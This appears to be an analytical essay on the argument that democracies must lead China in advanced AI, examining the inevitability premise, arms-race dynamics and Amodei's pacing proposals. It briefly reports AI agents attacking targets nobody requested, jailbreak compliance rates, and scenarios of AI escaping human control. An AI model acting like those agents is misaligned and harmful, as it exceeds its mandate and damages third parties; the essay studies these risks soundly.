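# The inevitability premise behind the claim that a democracy must lead in advanced AI

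## The argument that a democracy must lead in AI, and what it assumes

Many politicians, company heads and writers argue that a democracy must lead in advanced artificial intelligence because otherwise an autocracy will. The autocracy they usually have in mind is China. In the United States, people use this argument to defend limits on selling chips to China and to argue against slowing AI down.

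Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stated the claim directly in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The paper describes two imagined futures. In the first, Washington tightens its export controls (American and allied limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China), and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the controls stay leaky, Chinese labs are about level with American ones, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use it to automate repression.

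President Trump gave a shorter version of the argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Both men want America ahead of China but disagree about how fast it has to go, and the claim that a democracy must lead doesn't settle that question.

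Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closest to stating what the argument assumes. In a July 2024 newspaper article, which Fortune (2024) reported, he described a choice between a world where the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one where authoritarian governments use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. A third option would be a world in which nobody leads. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he has kept to the two-way framing since.

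### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some country will dominate the others through advanced AI.
2. That country will be either a democracy (in practice the United States with its allies) or an autocracy (in practice China).
3. Dominance by an autocracy would be far worse than dominance by a democracy.
4. So a democracy must lead.

Step 1 is the inevitability premise, the assumption that some country will dominate through advanced AI, so the only open question is which one. Advocates seldom defend it as a separate claim. They tend to imply it with phrases such as "whoever wins".

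Step 3 is motivated by fears of unlimited surveillance and of robot police who never refuse an order. A reader can accept those fears, and grant step 3 for the sake of argument, and still ask whether the world faces the choice that steps 1 and 2 describe.

A little arithmetic shows how much rests on step 1. Let D be the outcome in which a democracy comes to dominate, A the outcome in which an autocracy does, and N the outcome in which no country does. One of the three must happen, so

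P(D) + P(A) + P(N) = 1.

If step 1 is true, P(N) is zero and P(A) = 1 − P(D), so any increase in P(D) lowers P(A) by the same amount. Given step 3, anything that improves the democracy's chances is then worth doing, leaving aside any other drawbacks.

Without step 1, the subtraction no longer works. In a made-up example, if the democracy holds back, D and A each have a 10% chance and N has 80%. If it goes all out, D has 60%, A has 30% and N has 10%. Going all out improves the democracy's odds against the autocracy from even to two to one, but it also triples the chance of autocratic dominance, because the probability added to D and A comes from N.

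Whether the sprint is worth it now depends on how good N is. Let autocratic dominance have a value of 0, nobody dominating a value of 1, and democratic dominance a value of d. Holding back then has an expected value of 0.1d + 0.8, and going all out has an expected value of 0.6d + 0.1. The sprint is better only if d is greater than 1.4, meaning that democratic dominance is a good deal better than a world nobody dominates. Step 3 doesn't establish this, because it compares D only with A.

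The argument keeps some force even if Step 1 is not exactly true. Suppose P(N) were large but fixed, say 80% whatever the democracy did. Leading would still shift probability from A to D, but there would be less benefit to weigh against the drawbacks and dangers of hurrying. The serious problem arises when P(N) depends on what the democracy does, because an effort to lead can then raise the chance of the outcome it was meant to prevent.

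The sum also treats N as a tolerable balance among powers, but it could be much worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that people might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The AI would then dominate, rather than any country. Anyone who puts real estimates into the sum must therefore also consider how each course of action changes the odds of losing control.

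### The build, independence and dominance claims

The inevitability premise combines three claims:

- The build claim is that someone will build very powerful AI soon, whoever abstains.
- The independence claim is that how hard the rival races does not depend on what the democracy does.
- The dominance claim is that the country in front will be able to dominate the others.

If the build and dominance claims are both true, someone will build advanced AI and whoever does so first will gain power over everyone else, which makes P(N) small. The independence claim rules out the possibility that the democracy could make P(N) larger by holding back and so calming its rival.

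Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, the build claim would be true if companies in half a dozen countries were making very powerful AI for profit, so that no single country could prevent it by not building it. The independence claim would be false if the Chinese government also raised or cut its spending whenever the US government did. The dominance claim would be false if each company's best methods reached its competitors within weeks, because nobody would stay ahead long enough to dictate anything.

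The independence claim could hold even if very powerful AI were decades away. A Chinese government might want AI for its factories and hospitals, set its budget by a domestic plan and keep to that plan whatever Americans do. If present methods stalled, the country with the best systems would earn more from exports but gain no power over anyone.

The dominance claim could also be true even if advanced AI were not inevitable. Suppose a system would let its first owner disarm every rival, but only two governments could afford to build it. If each would rather have no such system in the world than see the other get it, and each stops when it sees the other stop, nobody builds the system even though being first would bring dominance.

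In everyday argument, people confuse the build claim with the independence claim, since "they'll do it anyway" can express either. The build claim is about whether the technology arrives at all, and the independence claim is about how hard a particular rival pushes. A rival could be certain to build powerful AI eventually and still work twice as fast if it feels threatened.

Mateusz, writing in May 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, divided the argument differently, into four theses that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a world-dominating advantage; that it would be good for the United States to gain this advantage first; that it can do so soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying is its best option even if rivals respond with efforts of their own. Anyone who holds the fourth thesis concedes that China may respond,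 and so has to show that the resulting race is worth having. Mateusz observed that advocates more often skip this step by saying China would race regardless, which is the independence claim.

### Lead, race and dominance

The argument starts with a claim about dominating but concludes with one about leading. Leading and dominating are easy to confuse, especially when a word like "win" can mean either.

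A lead in AI means being ahead in capability by a measurable margin. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that America led China by several months or more, but cautioned that such estimates are uncertain. Even in the company's favourable scenario, Chinese labs match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so China still gets the capability a year or two later. The dominance claim is one answer to whether that delay would let America impose its will in the meantime.

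Here, a race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Ordinary commercial or scientific competition, such as two firms improving their chatbots to win customers, is a race only if this fear drives it. A race doesn't require a clear leader, and a country can lead even if the one behind isn't straining to overtake it.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" for a different reason: it suggests a finish line. The company instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage, but it allows only two results, in which either democracies or authoritarian regimes shape the rules and norms of a world with AI. This is a milder form of step 1 that replaces "dominate" with "set the rules" and still leaves out the third option.

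Dominance is the ability to impose terms that other major powers cannot resist. It takes far more than being stronger. Mateusz cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed to get the governments it wanted even though its opponents were much weaker and were not major powers.

The strongest term in this debate is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to permit complete world domination. A country could dominate in the weaker sense without being able to run the world, for instance by forcing its rivals to sign an arms agreement they hated.

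Bostrom's definition still leaves room for argument about what counts as a decisive strategic advantage. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a test with two conditions. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so. The second condition excludes some weapons for some holders. A plague that killed nearly everyone might serve a terrorist group, but no democracy would use it. Pimpale also contrasts a decisive advantage with mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the victim could still strike back. A decisive advantage has to break that standoff, either by removing the victim's ability or willingness to retaliate or by making the retaliation bearable.

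One argument for democratic leadership starts from a worry that doesn't involve dominance, but its remedy brings dominance back in. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers a world where several powers each have their own very capable AI and none can overpower the rest. He thinks this could still go terribly, because each autocracy could use its AI to repress its own people permanently. That worry does not depend on step 1, but part of his remedy is a coalition of democracies with enough of an edge in AI to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Limiting what a major power does inside its own borders comes very close to imposing terms on it.

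### From Bostrom to 2026

In 2014, Bostrom asked whether any single AI project might get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. According to *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) summary of his chapter, the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, and a faster jump to superintelligence would widen that gap. The competitors he considered were projects, which might be quite small.

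Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described the contest as one between countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and that a lead of a couple of years, or possibly a few months, would be enough. He argued that America should assume an all-out Chinese effort in its planning, though he allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle its own industry with regulation.

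That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits until its rivals found it better to stop competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* that pursuing the entente would all but guarantee that China raced too, and so the inevitability premise would help make itself true.

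Similar language soon appeared in official documents. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 spoke of a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", a phrase that Pimpale quotes alongside Aschenbrenner's.

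By January 2026 Amodei was calling the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In the same essay he argued that because each generation of AI can help design the next, the leading country may keep extending its lead until no other country can catch up.

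## The case that the contest exists whatever democracies do

People who hold the inevitability premise mostly defend it by pointing to China's own reasons for wanting advanced AI. If the Chinese government wants the technology for its army, economy and police, those reasons will remain even if Americans hold back. Someone who believes this can dislike the contest and still think no American decision could end it.

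### The premise in Washington

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused, China might not, and Americans could then find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*).

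Vance raised this only as a question, whereas the independence claim is that China's effort would stay the same. But a government that thinks pausing alone would be a disaster can refuse to pause without being sure of that claim. A fair chance that China would carry on is reason enough.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter, telling the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk with AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He reasoned that China was willing to talk about AI because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The same week, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks voiced similar fears about China eroding the lead, according to Quaggin (2026)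 in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*.

Bessent's remark about talks is in tension with the independence claim. If China entered talks because America was ahead, then Chinese policy does respond to what America does. He may think that China responds to American strength but would not match American restraint. That position is consistent and may be the most defensible form of the independence claim, but it needs evidence about how Beijing reacts to restraint in particular.

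In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) based his argument on the stakes instead. He compared AI with the nuclear arms race and judged falling behind in AI to be far more dangerous. He relied on Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argued that America could always close a missile gap in the Cold War by building more missiles. Like Amodei in January, Brose thought that self-improving AI might make a gap in AI permanent.

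Anduril sells AI-driven weapons and would gain from a bigger effort, but Brose's argument still deserves an answer. If he is right, even a small chance of a Chinese sprint is worth guarding against. But his reasoning also applies to China, which is behind. Leaders in Beijing who agreed with him would want to speed up before the American lead became permanent. How hard they pushed would then depend on how far ahead America was, which contradicts the claim that the contest exists whatever democracies do.

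### China's reasons for building

The most concrete evidence for the independence claim is that China was investing heavily in chips years before the United States tried to withhold them. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing, the following year. The first broad American controls on AI chips came in October 2022. Anthropic's *2028* paper points to this order of events.

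So export controls did not create China's wish for a chip industry of its own. They may still have strengthened it. A simple formula separates the two questions:

China's effort = b + r × (America's effort)

Here b is what China would do anyway, and r is how strongly it responds to America. Judging by the early programmes, b is well above zero. The independence claim is that r is zero, but a country can have both a large b and a large r. Anthropic considers the worry that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking and replies that little evidence suggests China will catch up in chips. That reply is about whether China's effort will succeed, and it leaves the size of r open.

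China also has economic and military motives for developing advanced AI that have little to do with American provocation. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government programme called AI+ promotes the technology's use across the economy and the state. Anthropic also expects advanced AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which any large country would want. It gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

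The military motive is only partly independent of America. Anthropic reports that Chinese strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them, so how much military AI would satisfy them depends on how much the Americans have. The commercial motive looks more independent, since a Chinese company that sells chatbots would keep improving them whatever the Pentagon did. Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that money steers new technologies, but he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. This is a good reply to an American company that says it has no choice, but a weaker one to the independence claim, because American law has little control over what a Chinese company can profitably sell at home.

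Defenders of the premise also point out that many actors can build AI, and Amodei (2026) writes of a sizable number of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If one company abstains, its customers and engineers can go to another, which supports the build claim for companies. The case is weaker for countries. The *2028* paper names China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly skilled labs working at the frontier, so two governments have authority over nearly all the labs that matter most. If both decided to stop them, the number of labs would matter little, at least until a third country caught up.

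The urgency of the contest depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* predicted in January 2025 that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science and engineering. The *2028* paper likewise predicts transformative systems by 2028. If these forecasts are right, democracies have little time to wait and see what China does.

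Aschenbrenner thought that China could catch up by building power stations faster than America and by stealing secrets from American labs, which he considered badly guarded. Anthropic's account suggests that China's chances are weaker. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models partly to talent, but also to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, even if China tried just as hard, because its labs would have less to copy. That helps the other side of the argument, though the effect would fade as Chinese labs caught up and had no stronger models left to copy.

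### Promises between states

Even if both governments would rather slow down together than race, each would still need to know that the other had slowed. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one running a chatbot for customers when seen from outside.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a way to check such promises. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and the evaluators would report on whether it kept its safety commitments. Congress could require this of American companies but not of Chinese ones, and there is no authority above the two states that could require it of both. International relations scholars call the absence of such an authority anarchy. If a great power breaks a promise, the other powers have only their own means of responding, whereas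 a court can punish a company that breaks the law.

These are good reasons for a careful government not to rely on a Chinese promise, but they don't show that China would break one. They also support the independence claim less than its defenders tend to assume. A state that can't trust its rivals' promises has to watch their capabilities and adjust to those instead. An American announcement might therefore change China's behavior very little, while a slowdown that China could observe for itself might change it more.

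The difficulty of checking compliance with agreements can also change. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals on the Noahpinion blog, calls for faster work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. If that work succeeds, it will weaken one of the main arguments for the premise.

### A lead as room for safety

Someone who accepts that the contest will go on regardless still has to explain why being ahead helps. One reason is fear of what an autocracy would do if it led. The other is safety, an argument Aschenbrenner made most clearly in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a leader only two months ahead has no margin for safety, whereas one two years ahead can use some of that time to get superintelligence right. The Noahpinion proposals make much the same case and add that a longer lead would give America more leverage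 in negotiations.

Anthropic built the two scenarios of its *2028* paper around this idea. In the favourable one, Washington stops chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, tightens limits on chipmaking tools and deters distillation. The American lead of 12 to 24 months keeps growing. Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies, and American defenders use AI to better protect their networks from Chinese hackers. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and so strengthen the lead. Even in this scenario, the Chinese government spends more on chips, but its manufacturers stay years behind.

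In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster, in its army as well as its economy. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate data centres and models across poorer countries. Chinese hackers gain further access to infrastructure in America and most other countries.

The gap in the unfavourable scenario is close to the one that Anthropic estimated for May 2026, so Anthropic fears much the same gap at a time when AI is far more powerful. In both scenarios, China's ambition is a given and only US policy on chips and models varies. They are useful for comparing export policies, but they can't test the independence claim, because in neither does the US slow down or China slow in response.

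Anthropic gives two reasons why a close race would be dangerous. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence that it matters who leads, but they don't show that a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows.

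That second point is open to doubt. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of companies share the frontier, all of them American, and a two-year lead over China gives Anthropic no lead over OpenAI. Both would still feel the commercial pressure that Amodei blames, in his September essay, for a race to the bottom. Governments may not relax either. In September 2026, with the United States ahead, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anthropic could reply that a lead of several months is too small to reassure anyone and that a two-year lead would be different.

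Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which welcomed much of the White House's 2025 strategy, gives the strategy's title as "Winning the Race". The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But if there is no finish line, the problem is harder, because the leader never reaches a point where it can stop guarding its lead. It has to win back any months it spends on safety, or do without them later.

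### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026 Amodei thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would continue even if democracies slowed down. Puel (2026) recalls this in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, which introduces the French translation of Amodei's September essay. In June Amodei still wrote about cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he wanted the industry to slow down.

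He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He still considered the 2023 calls for a pause misguided, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought extra time had become worth having.

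His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Companies admit the embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due regard for the difficulty of checking compliance.

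Amodei puts a limit on the second step. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and gives two reasons. The Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were working to avoid, and if those risks did not materialise, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

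A little arithmetic makes the limit clearer. Let L be the democracies' lead in months, D the number of months by which they delay reaching some dangerous level of capability, and C the number of months by which China's arrival at the same level is delayed. Democracies get there first only if

D < L + C.

If nothing delays China, C is zero and democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead without falling behind. Amodei hopes that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". If democracies had a six-month lead and slowed down by a year, China would arrive six months before them. To stay ahead, they would need a lead of more than a year or a Chinese delay of more than six months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May is about as long as the delay that Amodei hoped for in September.

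So everything depends on C. Chip controls could raise C by slowing Chinese research, however hard the researchers try. A verified agreement could raise it by changing what China tries to do. C might also rise if Chinese labs had less American work to copy. The independence claim rules out only that China would ease off simply because it saw America do so.

The November essay keeps this structure. Amodei again rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He proposes American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls in place. The essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz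 (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills intended to do so.

Amodei no longer infers from "China will carry on" that "we can't slow down". He still holds the independence claim, but in a narrower form. He assumes in his planning that China won't slow merely because America does, and his limit makes no sense without that assumption. But in his third step he also assumes that Beijing might accept restraint as part of a bargain, in which case China's effort depends to some extent on what democracies offer. He still holds the dominance claim in full.

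In the November essay, he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He applies this only to competition between companies, but the field includes part of China's AI industry. If American progress also speeds up Chinese labs, r is not zero, even without a hostile act by either government.

### Too slow or too fast

Some critics of the two essays thought the slowdown was dangerous, and others thought it was too weak. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes the first view and agrees with Trump's remark about whoever wins. Thiessen warns that a freeze like those proposed for nuclear weapons would give Beijing the advantage. That objection doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which lets companies keep training models and limits the slowdown to the size of the lead.

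A better objection is that nobody knows the size of the lead. Anthropic itself calls such estimates uncertain. If the democracies believe they are eight months ahead and use six of those months for safety, but their lead is actually four months, they fall two months behind. On Brose's view, they might never recover. A cautious government would therefore use much less than its estimated lead, and if that lead is only several months, this could leave almost no time for safety.

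Puel calls Anthropic's commitments modest, although he notes that no lab had previously committed to such measures unilaterally. Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind them. Amodei wants Anthropic near the front so that its safety practices spread to other companies, but Mowshowitz thinks those practices are inadequate and that Anthropic is therefore speeding up the race to superintelligence for too little safety benefit. Karpf doubts that the company currently in the lead should have so much say over the pace.

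Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and a slightly better model doesn't by itself defeat an army. If that is right, democracies could delay their best models by more than their nominal lead without putting themselves at China's mercy. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI might escape human control, yet assumes the Chinese state will keep control of its AI.

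Chinese critics attacked the combination of restraint and rivalry. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whose remarks Stan reports, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. His complaint identifies the weakest point in the plan, which is that chip controls may make a bargain harder to get, although both are ways of raising C. Anthropic expects instead that a large American advantage will lead China to negotiate.

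Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 offers some evidence for each side. When Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, the Americans kept export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the system later that month, and in November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China was therefore willing to cooperate on something while the controls remained, but the alert system does not require either country to slow down.

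## The case that seeking the lead helps create the race

Critics of the inevitability premise don't have to deny that China wants advanced AI. They claim that an American campaign to stay ahead makes China pursue it harder, and that Americans then mistake the extra effort for proof of what China intended all along. The loop they describe has four steps:

1. American leaders and companies declare that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else.
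2. Acting on that belief, America speeds up its own work and restricts China's access to chips.
3. The Chinese government can't be sure that America only wants to be safe. It reads the two moves together as a bid for dominance, and speeds up.
4. Americans take the Chinese effort as proof that China was racing from the start, and return to step 2 with more conviction.

The writer Grace Werner set out most of this loop in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024). She pointed out that officials in Beijing can also read the warnings AI companies aim at Washington. If those officials believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to catch up or, failing that, to stop everyone else. She feared that trying to stop others might lead China to attack Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

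Werner thought the loop had already begun. After the American chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a chip fund of $47.5 billion. China's export restrictions look like retaliation. The fund is weaker evidence, because it was China's third in a decade and the first came years before the American controls.

### A belief that makes itself true

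In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined such a prophecy as a belief that is false at first but prompts behaviour that makes it true. He illustrated it with an imaginary bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour that it is insolvent sends depositors rushing to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. War was another of his examples. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring about the war.

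Merton saw why self-fulfilling beliefs are hard to correct. People who spread a false rumour that a bank is failing can point to the closed bank and say they were right. Similarly, an official who warned in 2024 that China would race could point to a Chinese crash programme in 2028 and feel vindicated, even if American policy had caused it.

Only part of the inevitability premise can come true like this, however. The claim that China is racing can start false and become true. But if the critics are right about the loop, China races because of what the United States does, so the independence claim, that China will race whatever the United States does, stays false even while events seem to confirm it. Racing alone doesn't make the dominance claim true either, since two countries can race hard and finish level.

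In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails. People who warn of Chinese dominance want their warning to work this way, by persuading Americans to act and so prevent that dominance. They might succeed and still cause a race that would not otherwise have happened.

The earlier formula for China's effort turns into a loop if America also responds to China:

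China's effort = b + r × (America's effort)

America's effort = a + s × (China's effort)

Here a is what America would do anyway, s is how strongly it responds to China, and b and r are the equivalents for China. Suppose that a and b are both 40 units of effort, and that r and s are both 0.5. The two efforts settle at 80 each, because 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80. Half of each side's effort is a response to the other, but an observer in Washington sees only the 80. If America stopped responding and held its effort at 40, China's would fall to 60. If r × s were 1 or more, the efforts would never settle, and both would keep growing until one side ran out of money. This invented example shows how China could have large ambitions of its own and still be reacting to America.

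Merton thought that history sometimes provides a test. White trade unionists in his day justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers. In industries where unions had admitted Black workers, those workers virtually stopped breaking strikes, which suggested that exclusion had caused the behaviour used to justify it. The equivalent test for AI would be to watch China during a period of American restraint, but nobody has been able to run it because America has not slowed down.

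### The security dilemma

Merton's bank failed because of a false rumour, but states can frighten each other without believing anything false. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended.

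Anthropic wants America to lead in AI by a year or two, partly to allow time for safety work, but Beijing could see that lead as a period in which America could do as it liked. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, describes his "spiral model" as an account of how states that seek only security can fuel competition and damage their relations.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is driven by the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that might lose its sovereignty reacts even to small or ambiguous threats. He added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

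The dominance claim, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) identifies as an assumption of the argument for racing, is dangerous to spread because anyone who believes it, in Washington or Beijing, will conclude that their country must not be second. Without that belief, America's lead would be a reason to relax, since the country in front has time to see what its rival does.

A bigger lead might not ease the competition. Jervis warned that when one state becomes safe by being much stronger than the rest, it can exploit them from that position, and they arm in response. Even if a large American advantage led China to negotiate, as Anthropic expects, China could also step up its own programme.

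Jervis also found a missing option in a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The army considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did. It admitted that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but it still recommended building because it feared a Russian railway with no British one. It did not consider the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis thought this strongly biased the analysis. The argument that a democracy must lead makes the same omission when it leaves out N, the outcome in which no country dominates.

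Jervis did not think reassurance always works. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, sets the spiral model beside a deterrence model that gives the opposite advice. Firmness works better against a rival that wants to expand and would see concessions as weakness, while reassurance works better with one that is mainly afraid, because threats confirm its fears. But a frightened state and an ambitious one may both arm quickly, so a government can't tell from the build-up alone which one it faces.

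The choice is easier when a state can protect itself in ways that clearly threaten nobody. AI offers few such ways, because a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Better security at American labs is one of the less threatening measures, since it would stop China from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without giving America a new means of attack. Chip controls are harder to present as defensive, because they work by holding China back.

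### What the critics disagree about

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), were early to apply these worries to AI. They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, which included careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

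Werner is closest to them in her concern with language. She believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but objects to saying so in a way that goads China into a sprint. She allows that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and the United States were lagging, but in August 2024 she thought China was about a year behind.

Tegmark thinks milder language would not solve the problem. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues against Amodei's entente of democracies. He calls the contest it would start a "suicide race" because he expects the AI to escape human control whichever side builds it. His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for its own country's sake, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft, and AI that nobody knows how to control would not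 meet them. The United States and China would not need to trust each other at the start.

Tegmark's plan depends on Chinese officials fearing uncontrolled AI as much as he does. He also predicts that the entente would make China race, but he offers no evidence about how officials in Beijing make decisions.

Rendall and colleagues, writing two years later, are more cautious and doubt that a race to superintelligence has started. They say that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to get there first, and that America has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were racing. They worry that America could provoke a race, and that America might then lose it, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of AI.

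They point out that states have attacked rivals to stop them from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or America would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres, but think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They complain that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let America reach superintelligence first, and that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They would rather America did more safety research and shared the results, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

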